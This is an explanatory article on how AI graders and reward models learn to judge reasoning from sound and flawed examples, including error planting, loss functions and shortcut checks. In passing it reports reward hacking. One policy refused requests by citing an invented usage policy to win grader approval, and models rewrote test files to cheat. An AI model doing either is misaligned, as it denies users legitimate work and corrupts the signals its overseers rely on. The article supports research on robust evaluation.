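# How flawed examples teach AI graders to recognise good reasoning

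## What is a grader, and what is it trained on?

A grader is an AI model that evaluates another model's work. Both are usually large language models, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Researchers also use the terms verifier, judge and reward model, which overlap in meaning. These models all do much the same task, which is to take a question and a proposed answer and produce a score, a verdict or a written list of faults. Developers train graders on examples of good and flawed work. The flawed examples include mistakes that models happened to make and mistakes that someone introduced on purpose.

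A learned grader can score work that has no simple check, though its score remains a proxy for quality. A program can compare the answer to an arithmetic problem with a known solution, or run code against tests. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that creative writing, open-ended questions and many long tasks allow no such check, and that people cannot keep up with the volume of work that models produce.

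Even where the right answer is known, matching it may not be enough. Suppose a ticket costs 12 after a 20% discount. What was the full price? The discount leaves 80% of the full price p, so 0.8p = 12 and p = 15. A model might respond in any of these ways:

| Answer | Reasoning given | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.8p = 12, so p = 15. Check: 20% of 15 is 3, and 15 − 3 = 12 | Excellent |
| 15 | 0.8p = 12, so p = 15 | Sound |
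| 15 | None; an unexplained guess | Mediocre |
| 14.40 | 20% of 12 is 2.40, so the full price is 12 + 2.40 | Near miss |
| 120 | None that fits the problem | Obvious error |

The fourth answer is a near miss because it takes the percentage of the wrong price but is otherwise much like a good answer. A program that compares only final answers would reject 14.40 and 120 but pass the other three, including the guess. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) argues for training graders that read the reasoning, because a model can reach a correct answer through bad logic or luck and because a proof often has no final number to compare.

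### Where graders are used

An early use of graders, still common, is to choose among several attempts at a problem. In 2021 Karl Cobbe and colleagues had a model write many solutions to each of a set of mathematics problems, labelled every solution right or wrong, and trained a grader on the labels. At test time, as *V-STaR* (2024) describes the method, the model again writes many candidates, and the one with the highest grade becomes the answer. This is called best-of-N, where N is the number of candidates. It can improve results greatly when the candidates usually include a good answer. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) pooled attempts from across the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench V2, a set of tasks that AI agents carry out on a computer's command line, and found at least one success on 98.9% of the tasks. Selection with their own grader reached 86.5%.

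In reinforcement learning, the grader's score becomes a training signal. The model being trained, called the policy, writes answers, the grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Shao and colleagues trained a proof-writing model this way at the Chinese company DeepSeek. Mathematicians first scored sample proofs 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fatally flawed). The researchers trained a grader to reproduce these scores, then used its scores on new proofs as the reward. With a large amount of computation at test time, the finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

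Using a grader's scores as a training reward exposes its flaws more than using them to select answers, because training moves the policy toward whatever raises the score. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained policies against small graders that had been trained on a larger grader's scores. When the small grader gave its score directly, the policy's reward kept rising while the larger grader's scores for its answers fell. When the small grader reasoned before scoring, the larger grader's scores rose too, but the policy had learned a trick that worked on both graders. It refused the request, cited an invented usage policy that the request supposedly broke, and added a note that the refusal was appropriate. An 8-billion-parameter model that did this beat Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in around 90% of comparisons on a creative-writing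 benchmark.

Graders also help people review work. OpenAI runs one on every internal code change, and by October 2025 the same system was handling more than 100,000 external changes a day. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the grader leaves a comment, the programmer changes the code in 52.7% of cases. Graders can also filter training data by throwing out poor examples written by a model, a use covered in the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025).

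### Kinds of grader

An outcome reward model gives one score to a complete answer. For reasoning problems, its training label usually records only whether the final answer was right. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), an influential paper on grading mathematics, trained its outcome reward model with the same label on every token of a solution, and at test time used the score at the last token as the score for the whole solution. In such a training set, the unexplained guess of 15 would be a positive example, just like the derivation that includes a check.

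A process reward model scores each step, so it needs step-level labels, and the near miss shows that these are not always obvious. The near miss begins with a true statement, that 20% of 12 is 2.40. It then mistakenly adds 2.40 to 12, as though the discount had been a fifth of the reduced price, but the sum is correct as arithmetic. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) labels a solution by the position of its first erroneous step because it is unclear what a correct step would mean after that point.

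Other developers label a step by having a model finish the solution from there many times and counting how often it reaches the right answer. Liu, Xu and colleagues stress that the two kinds of label can disagree, since a logically correct step doesn't always make a correct final answer more likely. The true statement about 2.40 would probably get a low label from this second method, because it tends to lead to the wrong answer, 14.40.

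Graders also differ in the form of their output. Many reward models are language models with a small extra layer that produces a single number. A judge is a language model that reads the question, the answer and some instructions, then writes its verdict as text, often after reasoning. A verdict on a coarse scale can lose information. On Terminal-Bench, Kwok and colleagues found that a standard judge gave both attempts the same score in 27% of comparisons. They avoided most ties by averaging all possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each, instead of keeping only the most likely score as a standard judge does.

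Developers can prompt a general model to act as a judge or fine-tune it by training it further on graded examples. The advantage of fine-tuning does not always last. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* that one family of process reward models was trained on 860,000 examples, and that later general models that are much smaller outperform the family's 72-billion-parameter model.

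A critic is a grader that writes out the problems it finds. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a critic built at OpenAI from a GPT-4 model. It quotes passages from a piece of code and comments on each. For code with errors that a model had made unprompted, human raters preferred model-written critiques to those of paid reviewers in 63% of cases. Critics also describe bugs that do not exist, and a person who trusts such a comment may break working code.

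### The two basic losses

Training adjusts a grader's internal parameters to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly its outputs fit the labels. In pointwise training each example is a single answer with its own label, and the usual loss is cross-entropy:

L = −[c log q + (1 − c) log(1 − q)]

Here c is the label, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a flawed one; q is the grader's estimate of the probability that the answer is correct; and log is the natural logarithm. Only one of the two terms counts for each example. The sound solution to the ticket problem has c = 1, so its loss is −log q, which is 0.11 when q is 0.9. The near miss has c = 0, so its loss is −log(1 − q), which is 2.30 for the same q. Training minimises the average loss over all examples, so a set made up mostly of correct answers tilts the grader towards acceptance. For a process reward model, c and q refer to a step,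 and the loss for a solution is the sum over its labelled steps.

In pairwise training each example consists of two answers to the same question, one of them marked better. The grader gives the better answer a score s⁺ and the worse one a score s⁻, and these can be any numbers at all. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, converts them into a probability P that the better answer wins:

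P = e^(s⁺) / (e^(s⁺) + e^(s⁻)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)) = σ(m)

The letter e stands for the base of the natural logarithm, and m = s⁺ − s⁻ is the margin, the score of the better answer minus that of the worse one. Dividing top and bottom by e^(s⁺) gives the second form. That form is the sigmoid function σ, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out, the grader should make the recorded preferences as probable as possible, and this amounts to minimising

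L = −log σ(m)

If the grader scores the sound solution and the near miss equally, the margin is 0 and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 if the sound solution scores 2 points higher, and rises to 1.31 if the near miss scores 1 point higher. The loss curve is steep where the margin is small or negative and nearly flat where it is large, so pairs that the grader already separates widely in the right order have little effect on its training.

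This loss depends only on the difference between scores. Adding 100 to the score of every answer to a question doesn't change the loss, so a grader can learn to rank 15 above 14.40 without learning any fixed score at which an answer becomes acceptable. The ranking is enough for best-of-N. Accepting or rejecting single answers also requires choosing a threshold, and a threshold that suits one question may not suit another.

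The same labels can often serve both losses. *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards* (2025) trains code graders with cross-entropy on single programs and with the Bradley-Terry loss on pairs of a correct and an incorrect program. The paper argues for pairs on the grounds that its grader only needed to rank programs, not predict an absolute reward.

### Measuring a grader's mistakes

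Suppose a grader accepts or rejects 1,000 answers, of which 900 are correct:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Flawed answers | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Correct work is the positive class, so an accepted correct answer is a true positive and an accepted flawed answer is a false positive. The detection rate is the share of flawed answers that the grader rejects (60 of 100, or 60%), and the false acceptance rate is the share that it accepts (40%). The false rejection rate is the share of correct answers that it rejects (45 of 900, or 5%). Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct (855 of 895, or 95.5%).

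Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 91.5%. That is only 1.5 percentage points higher than the score of a grader that accepts everything, which would be right about all 900 correct answers and score 90% with a detection rate of zero.

Graders in practical use run into the same problem. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compares two judges at Meta on 1,000 examples, 8.3% of which were violations. The first judge caught 76% of the violations and wrongly flagged about 15% of the other examples, while the second caught 57% and wrongly flagged about 8%. The second judge had the higher accuracy, 90% to 85%, but passing every example unread would have scored 91.7%, more than either judge. The paper recommends balanced accuracy, which is the average of a judge's success rates on violations and on non-violations. By this measure the first judge is ahead, 81%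 to 75%, and a grader that accepts everything scores 50% whatever the share of violations.

Precision also depends on the share of answers that are flawed. If half of the 1,000 answers were flawed and the grader kept the same error rates, it would accept 475 correct answers and 200 flawed ones, and precision would drop to about 70%. Precision is still the right figure for some purposes. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) considers a model that keeps producing answers until the grader accepts one. With unlimited attempts, the share of correct final answers approaches the grader's precision, so the grader's benefit is its precision minus the model's own accuracy. That is 5.5 points for the grader in the table and about 20 points when half the answers are flawed. A grader that accepts every answer has no benefit in either case, because its precision equals the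 model's accuracy.

Step-by-step benchmarks often apply a stricter test. ProcessBench is a collection of mathematical solutions in which human annotators marked the first wrong step, and a grader earns credit on a flawed solution only if it identifies that step. The main score is the harmonic mean of the success rates on flawed and on sound solutions. Researchers call it F1, though elsewhere F1 combines precision and recall. Zhou and colleagues cite several studies in which prompted graders tend to err by accepting flawed work, especially when a model checks its own solutions or those of a stronger model.

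### Natural and planted errors

A natural error is a mistake that a model makes on its own while trying to answer correctly. A planted error is one that a person, a rule or a model adds to correct work on purpose. The two can look identical. A model may arrive at 14.40 unaided, or someone may produce the same figure by replacing 0.8p = 12 with p = 1.2 × 12 in the correct solution. But natural and planted errors differ in which mistakes appear and how often. A rule that alters one number in a finished solution might produce 12 / 0.8 = 16, a slip that a capable model would seldom make.

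*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) distinguishes the two kinds of error only by origin, as wrong steps from the program that injects errors and wrong steps from the trained model, so that each can have its own test. McAleese and colleagues likewise kept two test sets for CriticGPT. One contained subtle bugs that contractors had inserted into code from ChatGPT. The other contained bugs that ChatGPT had produced and earlier raters had noticed. The inserted bugs were harder for people to spot and on average more severe, but they did not follow the natural distribution of model errors. The natural bugs were easier to spot partly because a person had already caught each of them once. A set of natural errors can therefore be unrepresentative too, because it may contain too few of the mistakes that people miss.

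Planting errors is useful because each error comes with its label. For *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), a model planted 150 errors, five in each of 30 pieces of work, and the records give each error's location, original and altered text, severity and correct answer. The records cover only planted errors, though, and the work could contain other defects. When a reviewing model correctly reported one of those, the scoring counted the report as a false alarm, so the reviewer's measured precision could be lower than its true precision.

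## Why might good examples alone not be enough?

Suppose a developer collects a thousand sound solutions, labels every one "correct" and trains a grader on them with the cross-entropy loss. Each label c is 1, so the term for flawed answers drops out, and the average loss over n solutions is

L = −(1/n) × (log q₁ + log q₂ + … + log qₙ)

Each −log q falls as q rises and reaches zero at q = 1. If the grader computes q as σ(s) from a score s, the slope of the loss with respect to s is −(1 − q), which is negative whenever q is below 1. Every example therefore pushes scores up, never down. The grader can reduce the loss by adding the same large constant to every score. If every score is 5, q is 0.993 and the average loss is 0.007, yet the grader would score 14.40 as highly as 15 on the ticket problem.

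If the training set contains only good answers, a grader that also accepts flawed answers could reach the same loss as one that accepts only correct answers. Training would not favor either one, because the two differ only on flawed answers. Pairwise training would be impossible, because its margin is the score of a better answer minus the score of a worse one.

### Many rules fit the same labels

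Adding some flawed examples makes constant acceptance costly, but it may leave open which rule the grader learns. Here are four answers to the ticket problem:

| Answer | Length | Result | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The discount leaves 80% of the full price, so 0.8p = 12 and p = 15 | Long (+1) | Right (+1) | Correct |
| 0.8p = 12, so p = 15. Check: 20% of 15 is 3, and 15 − 3 = 12 | Long (+1) | Right (+1) | Correct |
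| 14.40 | Short (−1) | Wrong (−1) | Flawed |
| 120 | Short (−1) | Wrong (−1) | Flawed |

Let the grader's score be s = a × length + b × result, where a and b are the weights it learns. Length and result agree in every row, so the loss depends only on the sum a + b. A rule that uses only length (a = 4, b = 0) therefore has the same loss as one that uses only correctness (a = 0, b = 4), 0.018 on each answer. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. If both weights start at zero, it would raise them equally and reach a blend such as a = 2, b = 2.

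A fifth answer, labelled flawed, reads "20% of 12 is 2.40, so the full price is 12 + 2.40 = 14.40." It is long and wrong, so its score is a − b. The length rule gives it a score of 4 and a 98% chance of being correct, for a loss of 4.02. The correctness rule gives it a score of −4, and the loss stays at 0.018. The blend gives it a score of 0 and a 50% chance of being correct, for a loss of 0.69. Further training on the five answers will shift weight from length to correctness.

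A short right answer would have separated the rules, because the length rule would reject a bare "15" labelled "correct", but adding more short wrong answers would not have. So once a training set has some flawed examples, a well-chosen good one can also expose a shortcut. Developers can look for such cases or build them, for instance as pairs that differ only in the flaw. The problem is harder in a real grader, because length, format and topic are easy to detect in the text but there is no ready-made input for correctness.

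### Gold's theorem

An older result reaches a similar conclusion without any loss function. E. Mark Gold's *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967) treats a language as a set of strings. A learner is given a class of possible languages, one of which is the target. It receives strings from the target one at a time, in any order, with every string appearing at least once. After each string it guesses which language is the target, and it succeeds if it eventually settles on the right one and never changes its guess again. A class is learnable if a single learner succeeds for every language in it and every order of strings. For a grader, the strings would be answers and the target would be the set of all acceptable answers.

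Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, gives a simple version of the theorem. Suppose a class of languages contains an endless chain L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on, where each language has all the strings of the one before and some more. Suppose the class also contains L∞, which has every string that appears in the chain and no others. Then no learner can learn the class from positive examples alone.

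The proof can use numbers in place of strings. Let Lₙ be the whole numbers from 1 to n, and L∞ all the positive whole numbers. An adversary shows the learner 1 repeatedly until it guesses L₁, then shows 1 and 2 until it guesses L₂, and so on. If at some stage the learner never makes the expected guess, the adversary repeats the same numbers forever, and the learner fails on a finite language. If the learner always makes the expected guess, the adversary eventually shows every number, so the target is L∞, and the learner fails because it never stops changing its guess.

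Negative examples remove the difficulty. The learner can guess L∞ until it sees a number labelled as outside the target, then guess all the numbers below the smallest number with that label. If the target is Lₙ, this guess is always right once n + 1 has appeared. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) explains that positive examples never include a counterexample to a guess that is too broad. Likewise, good examples alone never show that the grader that accepts everything is wrong.

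The theorem does not rule out all learning from good examples. It concerns classes of languages, and Johnson criticises writers who have read it as showing that an individual language is too complex to learn. Gold proved that the class of all finite languages can be learned from positive examples. The learner guesses that the language contains exactly the strings seen so far, as Clark and Lappin (2010) describe in *Computational Learning Theory and Language Acquisition*. Adding one infinite language to that class makes it unlearnable from positive examples alone.

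Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, apply the theory to a kind of grader. Their detector sees true statements one at a time and can check whether a language model would produce any particular statement. It must eventually settle on the correct answer to whether the model ever produces a false statement. They prove that, for a given collection of candidate sets of true statements, this is possible exactly when a learner could identify the right set from true statements alone. It is always possible if the detector also sees false statements labelled as false, because it can check whether the model would produce each one.

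Positive examples are enough when the candidates are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on, because the greatest common divisor of the numbers seen so far eventually settles on the right value. The paper mistakenly uses this collection as an example of one for which no detector exists. No similar method works for the chain in Gold's theorem, so whether positive examples are enough depends on the candidates.

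Karbasi and colleagues also contrast detection with generation. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan showed in 2024 that a learner in much the same setting can always learn to produce new correct strings from positive examples alone, as long as each candidate language is infinite. A generator can keep to strings that are safely inside the target language, but a detector also has to identify strings that fall outside it. In this idealised setting, good examples are enough to teach a model to write good work but often not enough to teach it to recognise bad work.

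### What changes for statistical learners

Gold's setting is much harsher than ordinary training in that the learner must succeed even if an adversary chooses the order of the examples. The absence of a string is never evidence against it, because the adversary may be holding it back. When examples come at random, absence does count as evidence. Clark and Lappin imagine five possible types of sentence, of which a learner has seen only three. A model that gives each of the three a probability of 1/3 fits the data better than one that gives all five a probability of 1/5. After ten sentences, the data are (5/3)¹⁰, or about 165, times as likely under the first model as under the second.

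This indirect negative evidence depends on the training objective. A language model spreads a total probability of 1 over all possible texts, so raising the probability of the texts it trains on must lower that of others. A grader trained with cross-entropy scores each answer separately, so it can give every answer a q of 1. A developer with only good examples could therefore get some negative evidence by training a language model to predict them and treating improbable answers as suspect.

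But an improbable answer may still be correct. Clark and Lappin point out that if an ungrammatical sentence has any chance of occurring, some long grammatical sentences will be less probable, so no probability threshold separates grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. A grader that relied on probability alone could likewise prefer a proof with a common mistake to an unusual but valid one.

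Gold's criterion of success is also stricter than a grader needs, because the learner must find exactly the right language. A grader that is wrong about a few strange answers may still be useful. But Gold also gives the learner unlimited time, which is unrealistic. Johnson shows that with any fixed limit on the number of examples, no learner can reliably tell even two overlapping languages apart, because the adversary can show only strings that belong to both until the limit is reached. He compares Gold's theorem to Gödel's proof that no accurate calculator can compute every truth of arithmetic, which causes no trouble for actual calculators.

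Drawing examples at random does not always remove the problem. Karbasi and colleagues state that their results carry over to randomly drawn data, while Clark and Lappin cite work by Dana Angluin and others showing that random data can largely make up for missing negative examples. Both claims can hold because the results Clark and Lappin cite restrict the distributions the data may come from and ignore how much computation learning requires. How much a practical grader can learn from good examples alone therefore depends on the data and the training method, which Gold's theorem does not specify.

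### Discriminators trained on human work

Some graders learn from negatives even when the developer supplies only good examples. One kind, called a discriminator, estimates whether an answer came from a person or from the policy. It trains on the developer's human demonstrations and on the policy's own answers, which serve as negatives. The loss is the usual cross-entropy, with c = 1 for human answers and c = 0 for the policy's.

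These labels record who wrote an answer, not whether it is right. The best possible discriminator outputs ρ / (ρ + π) for an answer that people give with probability ρ and the policy gives with probability π. For example, if people write a particular patch for a bug 3% of the time and the policy writes it 1% of the time, the output is 0.75 whether or not the patch works. Any answer that both give equally often gets 0.5, whether it is correct or mistaken.

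Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, tested how much such a signal conveys about correctness. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 22,000 faulty Python programs, each paired with a human fix. When the reward combined unit tests with a discriminator, the share of bugs fixed rose from 50% to 65%, and the edits stayed small, like those of human programmers. With the discriminator alone, the edits were also small, but accuracy did not improve. The researchers attribute this to demonstrations showing the size of an edit directly but its correctness only implicitly. In a separate experiment on stories, a discriminator that read the full text relied heavily on length, as in the ticket example. Training was more stable when it read short descriptions of plot, style and tone instead.

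The policy's answers can still supply useful negative examples. In another of the experiments, models had to solve an arithmetic puzzle but could also earn the reward by rewriting the file that tested their solution. Models trained on the test result alone cheated in more than 96% of cases, even with a penalty for drifting from their starting point. Adding the discriminator reduced this to 1%, although a tenth of the demonstrations contained the cheat. Cheating rose briefly early in training and then fell, probably because the discriminator had learned to treat cheating as a sign that an answer came from the policy.

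In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) got better results on correctness without an answer checker. Their grader compares an expert's answer with the policy's answer to the same question and is rewarded for identifying the expert's, though it can also declare a tie. The researchers chose this design because a grader that scores one answer at a time gives increasingly random rewards as the policy approaches the expert's level. On a set of mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter policy trained this way was 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best alternative that used no checker. On a simpler task, combining four numbers to make 24, the method nearly matched training with a checker.

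The comparison may explain why this result differs from the bug-fixing result. In mathematics, an expert's answer to the same question is close to an answer key. Cai and colleagues' grader also reasons before it chooses. The tasks and models differ too, so the two papers do not show which factor matters.

A third method adds copies of the demonstrations with planted errors. In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) argue that a grader trained to separate expert reasoning from the policy's will mostly learn style. They therefore move the policy's solutions into the positive set when the final answer matches the expert's, and add the corrupted expert solutions to the negative set, so that both sets contain both styles. The labels are still imperfect because a solution that reaches the right answer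 by a lucky guess counts as positive.

Using the resulting grader to choose among 16 attempts raised accuracy by up to 17.4 points over a single attempt. The grader also located reasoning errors with up to 86.1% accuracy. These figures are for the whole method, so they do not show how much the corrupted solutions contributed.

### Graders without labelled errors

Gadetsky and colleagues train their unsupervised process reward model on mathematics solutions, many of which contain mistakes, without using step labels or known answers. They use an existing language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, to judge which steps are wrong. They insert a plus sign after each step they suppose is correct and a minus sign after the supposed first error, then read off the probability that this language model gives to each sign.

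Take the near miss from the ticket problem, with made-up probabilities. Its first step is "20% of 12 is 2.40", and its second is "so the full price is 12 + 2.40". Suppose the model gives a plus sign a probability of 0.9 after the first step and 0.3 after the second. The score for each possible position of the first error is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities of its signs:

| Supposed first error | Signs | Score |
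|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | − | log 0.1 = −2.30 |
| Step 2 | + − | log 0.9 + log 0.7 = −0.46 |
| None | + + | log 0.9 + log 0.3 = −1.31 |

The second step has the highest score, so the method places the error there. In training, the researchers join many marked solutions into one long text, so that the earlier ones act as examples for the later ones. They then train the grader to choose error positions that give the whole text a high score. This created a problem much like constant acceptance, because the joint score could become very high when every solution had the same label, wherever the errors were. The researchers had to add a correction, and they also added a term to the objective that rewards the grader for spreading out its predictions.

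The finished unsupervised grader did as well as a supervised one at choosing among eight attempts. Average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks was 60.1% with the unsupervised grader and 60.0% with a process reward model trained on the same solutions with human step labels. The unsupervised grader also worked better as a training reward. One 7-billion-parameter policy learned to exploit the supervised grader within 50 training steps, but it completed its training with the unsupervised grader and showed no sign of exploiting it.

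A judge that developers prompt but don't train has no grading examples to learn from. Gadetsky and colleagues used one as their baseline, with the same language model and scoring as their trained judge, and applied it to each solution separately. On ProcessBench, its F1 score was 49.8 for grade-school problems and 26.6 for the hardest competition problems, while the trained version scored 58.3 and 39.8. The prompted judge could therefore partly tell good steps from bad ones, though much less well on hard problems.

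In both cases the information about errors was already in the language model. Some of it probably comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text. That text includes mistakes, corrections and arguments about who is right. Some of it may be indirect evidence of the kind that Clark and Lappin describe. A model trained on many accurate biographies of Einstein will assign a low probability to the wrong year for his Nobel Prize, even if it has never been shown that year marked as an error. Later training may also have contributed. Gadetsky and colleagues say that the model's later training included no labels for individual reasoning steps, but it could have included other feedback on good and bad answers. None of these experiments separates the possible sources.

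Formal proof checkers need no examples, good or bad. A proof checker is a program that tests whether each line of a proof follows from earlier lines under fixed rules, and rejects any line that does not. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, classes proof checkers, compilers and unit tests as symbolic verifiers rather than learned ones. The rules, or the expected results that someone wrote into the tests, define what counts as wrong, so these verifiers cover only what people specified. A proof checker cannot check whether the formal statement captures the intended question, and unit tests miss any bug they do not trigger. The textbook also describes hybrids that run tests first and then use a learned judge to assess style, explanation or safety, and that judge must still be taught what bad work looks like.

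### The claim that survives

A grader needs contrast between good and bad reasoning, which examples all labelled "correct" do not provide. But the errors may not have to be planted on purpose, because policies make plenty of natural errors and a pretrained model may already recognise many of them. Planted errors are useful only if they expose shortcuts that natural errors leave in place, or supply mistakes that the training set would otherwise lack. Testing this requires training the same grader with and without them.

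## How are errors planted in good work, and does training on them help?

People can plant errors in correct work by editing it by hand, applying an automatic rule, or having a language model rewrite it with a flaw. A model can also write a good answer to a slightly different question, which serves as a bad answer to the original. But some edits leave the work correct, and others leave traces that a grader could learn to spot instead of the flaw, so developers need to check the results before training on them.

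### Planting methods

Human editors can plant errors that take some expertise to notice. In an example from McAleese and colleagues, ChatGPT wrote a correct Python function that makes n separate empty lists. The editor changed it to make a single empty list and repeat it n times. The output looks the same, but all n entries refer to one list, so adding an item to one entry adds it to all.

Rules take less effort and can produce thousands of errors. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) takes the reference solutions to 974 Python problems and changes each in one place, for example by swapping a comparison operator, moving the end of a range by one or dropping a condition. Rules can also remove or reorder steps. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) edited records of an AI agent's work as a personal assistant. One rule deletes an action, such as looking up an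 account, along with its result. Another moves the action to after the agent's final reply, too late to affect it.

When a rule changes one step of a solution, the later steps may no longer fit. Chi and Wang (2026) address this in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*. They start with a chain of logical deductions verified by a symbolic prover, a program that applies fixed rules of inference. They corrupt one step, for instance by changing its conclusion or applying a rule backwards, and recompute every later step as if the corrupted one were true. They then translate the sound and flawed chains into ordinary language with the same names and background, so that the two differ mainly in their reasoning.

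In the ticket problem, this kind of rule could turn "0.8p = 12, so p = 15" into "0.2p = 12, so p = 60", which uses the discount in place of the share of the price that remains. If p were not recomputed, the flawed version would read "0.2p = 12, so p = 15". A grader could reject that because 0.2 × 15 is 3, not 12, without checking whether 0.2 was the right number.

Language models can plant errors in prose, where simple rules are of limited use. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) planted errors in research papers, including false claims and flaws in logic or experiments, and had a model explain why each edit was wrong. Developers can also train the model that writes the errors. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) trains a generator to corrupt correct steps so that the grader still accepts them.

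In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) had a model alter the question instead of the answer. Suppose the ticket question becomes "A ticket costs 12 and the price rises by 20%. What is the new price?" A good answer is "20% of 12 is 2.40, so the new price is 12 + 2.40 = 14.40." As an answer to the original question, this makes the same mistake as the near miss, although the model that wrote it reasoned correctly.

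Both methods can also go wrong:

| Change | Resulting answer | Usable as a flawed example? |
|---|---|---|
| Replace 0.8 with 0.2 and recompute | 0.2p = 12, so p = 60 | Yes |
| Replace 0.8 with 0.2 and leave the rest | 0.2p = 12, so p = 15 | Only if the label covers the reasoning, since the final answer is right |
| Multiply both sides of the equation by 10 | 8p = 120, so p = 15 | No, the solution is still correct |
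| Answer a question about a 20% price rise | 12 + 2.40 = 14.40 | Yes |
| Answer a question about "a fifth off" | 0.8p = 12, so p = 15 | No, the two questions mean the same |

How an error is planted also affects how hard it is to find. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested people and models on planted flaws in chains of reasoning. Both had more trouble noticing a missing premise than a contradiction or a fabricated fact. Deleting a premise leaves no false statement to point at, so a grader trained only on altered numbers and false claims would get no practice with this kind of flaw.

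### Checking that the work is wrong

For code, the usual check is to run tests. *Honesty Is a Race* kept an altered program only if it failed at least one hidden test and the original passed them all. This left 7,358 buggy programs for 726 of the problems.

Chi and Wang use the prover similarly, discarding an example if the corrupted conclusion still follows from the earlier steps. In the ticket problem, this check would remove 8p = 120, which follows from 0.8p = 12. The check doesn't work for every kind of error, because a step that applies a rule backwards can still end in a true statement. For those errors, they instead confirm that the step breaks the intended direction or order of the reasoning.

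No test suite can confirm that an edit to prose has introduced an error. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* used a model to look for evidence elsewhere in the edited paper that contradicted each edit, and a person then reviewed a sample of 40 edits. The reviewer judged 33 to be real errors, 2 not to be errors and 5 to be ambiguous. Some edits replaced only part of a number, turning 5 × 10⁻⁶ into the malformed 5 × 10⁻¹² 10⁻⁶. Others produced a claim that was unsupported but not provably wrong, because nothing else in the paper clearly contradicted it. In a training set with the same failure rate, about one in six planted errors would have a doubtful label, and the grader could learn from these to reject acceptable work.

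### Checking that the grader cannot spot the edit

If every flawed example contains an edit and no sound example does, a grader can reach a low loss by looking for signs of editing. A change of style or a variable name that no longer fits might reveal the edit. Length caused the same problem in the earlier ticket example.

Researchers can look for such a shortcut by training a simple classifier that cannot follow the content and measuring how well it predicts the labels. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for graders that look for fabricated citations, gave such a classifier only the title's length, the number of authors and the year. The classifier was 4.6 percentage points more accurate than always choosing the more common label, just under the paper's 5-point threshold for evidence of an exploitable shortcut. Passing this test doesn't show that the planted citations are realistic, and the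 benchmark had too few real fabrications, only about 5 to 20 of each type, to show that the planted ones resembled them.

Xin (2026), in *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut*, ran a similar test on 700,000 multiple-choice questions. Each question hides a passage from a real document, and the wrong options are plausible replacements written by a model. A classifier that used only surface statistics, such as word length and the share of rare words, ranked a random real passage above a random replacement 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On code it did no better than guessing. Xin inspected ten of the code questions and found that every wrong option differed from the right one by a single token, which left the classifier almost nothing to use.

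A more demanding test uses a language model as the classifier. McAleese and colleagues trained models of many sizes to predict whether a contractor had tampered with a piece of code. Small models did poorly, and accuracy rose smoothly with size. The tampering therefore probably left no trivial giveaway, but the result does not show whether the large models detected the bugs themselves or subtler traces of editing.

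Developers can also make a grader demonstrate the error. In *Honesty Is a Race*, half the programs in the reinforcement learning set are buggy. To earn the reward for finding a bug, the model must supply an input on which the buggy program and the original behave differently. A model that recognised an edit without understanding it could rarely produce such an input.

### Matched controls

A more direct remedy is to edit the sound examples too. For each flawed version, the developer makes a twin with a similar edit that leaves the work correct. The twin of "0.2p = 12, so p = 60" could be "8p = 120, so p = 15", since both change the numbers in the original equation.

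The pairwise loss shows why it helps to pair a flawed answer with an edited twin that lacks the flaw. Let e be the points a grader takes off for signs of editing, and f the points it takes off for the flaw itself. If the better answer in each pair is the unedited original, the margin between the two scores is m = e + f. A grader that only spots edits (e = 4, f = 0) then has the same loss, 0.018, as one that only spots flaws (e = 0, f = 4). If the better answer is the edited twin, and the two edits are equally noticeable, e appears in both scores and cancels, leaving m = f. The grader that only spots edits then has a margin of 0 and a loss of 0.69, and training can reduce that loss only by raising f.

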